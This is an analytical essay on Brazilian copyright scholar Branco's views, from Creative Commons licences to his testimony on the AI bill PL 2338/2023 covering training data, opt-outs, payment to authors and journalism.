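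Creative Commons licences are irrevocable. The rights holder can stop distributing a work, or release a new edition on different terms, but cannot withdraw the permission already given for the old one. Branco and Britto defend this with a hypothetical based on São Paulo's teaching materials, in which one town adapts a booklet and a second town adapts that version. If São Paulo could cancel the original licence, the second town would be using a text it had received lawfully but could no longer safely distribute.

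They add that authors can already transfer all their economic rights permanently, so they should be free to give up less. But the law presumes that authors are paid for such a transfer, and they usually know who is receiving the rights. Someone who posts a photograph under a Creative Commons BY license may earn nothing and never learn who uses it.

Brazilian law may also let authors withdraw works they have released under these licences. Article 24 gives them a moral right to take a work out of circulation, even after authorising its use, if that use harms their honour and image. Because the licences leave moral rights intact, an author could argue that this right still applies. The author must first compensate third parties, where appropriate, which could be impossible in practice once thousands of people have copied the work.

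## How did his copyright work lead to questions about AI?

Branco's testimony on AI starts from the same problem as his first book, which is that copyright law works by restricting copies while technology keeps making copying easier. On 10 September 2025 he spoke to the Chamber of Deputies committee on the AI bill (PL 2338/2023). According to the transcript (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), he compared the debate to the one over music downloads and the file-sharing service Napster twenty-five years earlier. Some people then wanted to make downloading a crime. He said a new business model proved more workable, in which services such as Spotify and Netflix sold access instead of discs. He wanted legislators to consider how a copyright rule would affect the market, and not to expect copyright to solve everything.

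On 3 August 2026, Branco spoke by video to the Social Communication Council, which advises Congress on the media. At the same meeting, Marina Pita, deputy secretary for digital policy in the president's communications office, drew a different lesson from Napster, saying it had tried to license music and failed because the record companies had the power to refuse (Senado Federal, 2026). She argued that rights holders are now the weaker side, so the law has to require payment if a licensing market is to form quickly.

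### The bill and its copyright articles

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in May 2023. The Senate voted on it on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. A special committee there appointed Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's version.

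The Chamber has moved slowly since. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the Chamber and Senate reached an agreement, according to Lins (2026) in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Ribeiro was still drafting his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*, and the council was still waiting for it on 3 August. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero (2026) in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. Branco therefore discussed the articles of the Senate version, which the deputies may change.

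The four most relevant of them deal with AI training and with text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data. This analysis is also a step in training.

| Article | Senate version | Branco's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | Developers disclose the protected content they used, in a summary | Set a technical standard for the summary, and disclose by dataset |
| 63 | Some non-commercial mining is free | Drop the non-commercial condition, and require that the use not compete with the work's normal exploitation |
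| 64 | Rights holders may forbid the use of their works (opt-out) | Define clearly what an opt-out does |
| 65 | Whoever uses protected works for mining, training or development pays the rights holders | Free mining of lawfully accessible works, with payment after an opt-out or under a licence |

### Free mining and its limits

Branco would reverse the default in Article 65, so that a developer could train on a news site anyone can read unless the publisher had opted out. The developer would need a licence for structured databases and paywalled articles. In 2026 he asked Congress to define "lawful access" objectively, since his scheme depends on it.

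The proposal extends his older argument that Brazil's limitations on copyright are too narrow. But his books mostly defended students, teachers and film-makers, and free mining would also benefit companies that sell products. The proposal also reverses the method of Creative Commons, because under an opt-out a work is open until the rights holder objects.

Branco's change to Article 63 would allow a firm to mine climate records for profit, since it hardly competes with the people who compiled them, but would restrict a non-profit's free image generator, which may take work from illustrators. A ban on commercial use would do the opposite. His wording resembles a test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Luca Schirru, a specialist at Ibict, a federal institute for information science, made the related point in 2026 that much mining has nothing to do with generative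 AI. He wanted Article 63 to cover journalism again, as earlier versions had. The fact-checking project Aos Fatos, for example, scans social media for phrases common in disinformation.

The government's representatives doubted that an opt-out protects rights holders. João Brant, the secretary for digital policy, said in 2025 that rights holders in Europe found it ineffective because technology companies have so much more power. As an example, he said OpenAI had stopped answering emails from the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* about a deal but was still collecting its content about 45,000 times a month, despite the paywall. Marcos Souza, secretary for copyright at the Ministry of Culture, added in 2026 that European publishers who opted out had also lost their place in search rankings. The government wants to ban such retaliation and require platforms to provide a technical way to opt out. Those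 rules would also fit Branco's scheme, and without them his opt-out would give small publishers little protection.

Disclosure raises a similar difficulty. In his 2025 slides, Branco asked for summaries with machine-readable metadata in an interoperable format. In 2026 he put more weight on public trust. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) opens its account of his talk with his view that transparency serves the governance of communication and not only rights holders. He considers a full list of works impossible, because many works have no title and others share one. Naming the datasets is more practical, but a photographer who learns that a developer used a dataset may still not know whether it included her pictures, which would make it hard to prove that the developer had ignored her opt-out.

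In 2025, Diogo Cortiz, a technology researcher at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, pointed to another gap. Many AI systems now search the web while answering a question, so even a developer that can list its training data cannot list in advance what the system will fetch for each user.

### Does training use the work at all?

The case for payment depends on whether training counts as a use of the work, which Branco called an open technical question in 2025. Some witnesses had told the committee that training reproduces works, and others that it only extracts data from them. Victor Drummond, a copyright professor who heads Interartis, a rights association for actors, answered that Article 29 of the Copyright Law covers more than reproduction, because its last item includes any other kind of use, even kinds not yet invented. Branco, a former student of Drummond's, supplied the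 wording for him, but still did not know whether a developer uses the work or only data taken from it.

At a hearing in August 2026, Branco sounded more definite. He said he fully agreed with Souza and that nothing in the present law, either in Article 29 or among the limitations, authorises training without permission. Souza went further, counting at least seven violations for each work and each use, including mining, converting text into the units a model processes, storing it in a database, breaking technical locks and separating the work from its author's name.

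Branco's two statements are compatible, because a developer needs permission only if it uses the work, and he did not say in 2026 that he had settled the technical question. But he then treated training as an ordinary matter of copyright, which he had declined to do a year earlier. His reading of the limitations follows from his books. If the law barely allows a student to photocopy a chapter, it is hard to argue that it allows a developer to copy millions of books.

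Brazilian courts have barely addressed the question. *Folha* sued OpenAI, and by August 2026 they had settled. Souza saw the settlement as a sort of confession, but companies also settle to avoid cost and uncertainty.

### Why he expects training to leave Brazil

Branco told the deputies that his territorial argument was perhaps the most important thing he had to share. It runs as follows:

1. Article 65 makes payment the general rule, so training in Brazil becomes more expensive.
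2. Under Article 5(2) of the Berne Convention, the law of the country where an author claims protection determines how far that protection goes. A Brazilian novelist who objects to copying in the United States has to rely on US law.
3. Other countries allow some training without payment. A 2019 European Union directive permits mining in certain cases, and some US decisions have treated training as fair use.
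4. Developers train abroad and sell the finished models in Brazil. Brazilian authors and rights holders receive nothing, and Brazil develops no competitive models of its own.

The Berne rule also appears in Branco's work on the public domain, and in 2025 he illustrated it with works that enter the public domain in one country before another. He also said that the author must sue in the foreign country. This goes slightly beyond the article, which determines which law applies but not which court hears the case.

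In 2025 Branco cited a recent US decision on the AI company Anthropic as allowing training but not the downloading of pirate libraries. His account is broadly right. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge in California held in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Branco also said that payment was necessary, but the judge required no fee for training itself and left damages for the pirated copies to a later trial. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the model's answers copied their books, so the ruling does not show how a US court would treat outputs that do.

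In 2026 Branco thought it unlikely, partly for geopolitical reasons, that the United States would turn against training on lawfully accessible works. Souza was less sure and was waiting for a decision in the *New York Times* case against OpenAI. He also told the council that the week before, a Munich court had ruled in favor of GEMA, a German music rights society, and against the AI music company Suno. Branco's argument depends on training remaining free abroad, which these cases make less certain.

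He also gave no figures showing that copyright payments would determine where companies train their models. Ribeiro said at the 2025 hearing that only 20% or 30% of the country's data processing takes place in Brazil, perhaps less. If data centres are already scarce, developers may train elsewhere regardless of what Article 65 requires.

Brant objected that the risk exists under any model, including an opt-out. If a Brazilian publisher opts out at home, a developer can still train in a country that ignores the request. Branco replied that Brant was quite right, but that Brazil still needed flexible rules to encourage innovation. This concedes a good deal, since free mining might keep some developers in Brazil but would not bring Brazilian authors any money from developers who train abroad.

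Under the government proposal Souza described in 2026, a company would owe payment if its AI system was on sale in Brazil, even if it had done all the mining and training elsewhere. He compared this with data protection laws, which already apply to companies abroad. The rule would remove most of the advantage of moving that work abroad, at least for companies that want Brazilian customers.

In his talk that morning, Branco had already discussed the idea of applying Brazilian law abroad. He thought it might cause problems under international law and would favour large companies in any case, because they can afford licences for big collections, while start-ups and non-profits may have to leave the market. He suggested gradual rules, or different ones according to a developer's size. Schirru noted that other parts of the bill already have lighter rules for small companies and open models, but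 the copyright section does not. Pita proposed collective management, in which an association licenses many works at once, so that a developer deals with one office. That would reduce the cost of negotiating, but a start-up would still have to pay the licence fee.

### Who would receive the money

Under Article 65, payment goes to rights holders, who are often not the authors. Branco told the deputies that this was correct as copyright law but did not solve the social problem.

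Drummond thought payment could solve part of the problem. He described the money as compensation, not a price for each use, and wanted associations like his to distribute it. During the pandemic, 1,200 of the roughly 3,000 members of his association, Interartis, asked for help, many for R$600 to buy food, and it could pay only a little over a hundred of them. Branco replied that they did not disagree, because he too wanted authors and actors at the centre of any payment. But Drummond also said Brazilian actors currently receive nothing when others reuse their performances. A law that pays "rights holders" will help them only if it also gives them a right to be paid.

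Pita saw less of a problem. She argued that companies and artists depend on each other for income, so if rights holders prosper, the work they buy will become more valuable. This may be true for a songwriter whose publisher wants more songs, but it does little for one who sold her rights years ago. The argument also depends on companies continuing to buy work from people.

Souza offered a more direct solution. The government proposes to make individuals' payment inalienable, so that authors could not sell or waive it, and to have associations collect it for them. Caio Loures, a member of the council, asked Branco whether this would work, particularly in film, where the law presumes that contributors assign their rights to the producer.

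Branco said it could work for everything authors have already created. He reasoned that because training is a new use, the right to authorise it should belong to the author. The Copyright Law's rules on contracts support that reading. One of them limits an assignment to forms of use that existed when the contract was signed. That rule had been an obstacle in his book on Creative Commons, where he wanted licences to cover future technology, but it helps authors who signed contracts before anyone trained AI on their work. He did not answer the question about film.

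### Work that artists will not be hired to do

Branco worried more about substitutive use, in which people use AI output instead of an existing work or instead of hiring someone to make a new one. Talent once limited how well a person could learn to paint like an artist they admired, even with lessons. Now someone with no talent can use AI to get an acceptable picture for a book or a tune for a company video. Copyright has never protected style, and he said AI makes this a problem in a way it was not before.

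An inalienable right to payment would compensate an illustrator for drawings that a developer has already used, but it would not replace the commissions she later loses partly because of what the model learned from them. Branco called the loss of future work harder to regulate. Souza did not see a dilemma, because payment for mining and training would at least give creative workers some income from their past work. Such payments would help an illustrator with thirty years of drawings much more than one who is just starting.

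Branco's own proposals do not close the gap either. In 2025 he recommended a rule treating outputs that substantially reproduce a protected work as copyright infringement, even if the training was lawful. The rule would cover a chatbot that prints a full newspaper article, as Souza said ChatGPT had done when his staff tested it, but not a new picture that copies no particular drawing and saves a publisher the cost of an illustrator. Branco also called for a general disincentive to substitutive use, but did not say what form it should take.

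Schirru was more specific. He suggested a *Cide*, a federal levy for a specific economic purpose, on large commercial generative AI systems that threaten to replace human work. The money could pay for public AI infrastructure, cultural programmes and a basic income for creative workers. Companies would owe the levy for putting such a system on the market, regardless of where they trained it or whose works they used.

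Souza feared that companies would complain about paying twice and that Congress would then keep only the levy, probably at a low rate. Pita added that a levy cannot replace copyright, a private right that people could still enforce in court. Schirru agreed that the two could coexist and that the levy would need a separate law. The ministry kept to its priority. In September, Menezes and Souza (2026) again called for payment for copyright works used as an input to generative AI, in *Direito autoral é insumo para a IA generativa e deve ser remunerado*. Margareth Menezes became minister of culture in 2023.

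Branco only briefly addressed who is the author of AI output. He told the council that people can create works "with the help" of these tools, and that the author in copyright law is a natural person. Souza was more specific, saying that someone who writes an article and has ChatGPT correct it remains the author, but that an article produced from a typed request alone is not a work and has no protection. Branco's thesis takes a broad view of the public domain that includes works the law never protected, so on that view anyone could presumably copy such an article. A company that generates a picture from a prompt instead of using its illustrator might then be unable to stop competitors from using the picture.

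### Journalism

Branco treated journalism as a separate case at both hearings because its main cost is finding facts, which copyright does not protect. An AI system can restate the findings of a long investigation in new words without infringing copyright. Pita replied that journalism also involves selection, context and opinion, which copyright can protect. That applies more to a long analysis than to the single fact that made an investigation worth funding.

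Souza gave the council figures from a study published by the European Parliament. The share of searches in which the user reads the answer on Google without clicking on anything rose from 56% in 2024 to almost 69% in May 2025. *Business Insider* lost 55% of its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, and then cut 21% of its staff. That period began before ChatGPT existed, so some of the loss may have other causes.

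In 2025 Branco pointed to competition law and to rules against unfair competition and parasitic use, where one business lives off another's investment. He did not propose to extend copyright to facts. He had taken a similar approach in his thesis, where he rejected a new right for publishers in their editions of free works but accepted that an exact copy could be unfair competition. In 2026 he asked for a specific debate on how to pay for journalism, without proposing a scheme. News organisations have interests on both sides of the bill. Carla Egydio, who represents digital news outlets, wanted AI companies to pay for articles, but also wanted Article 63 to let journalists mine other people's material to check facts.
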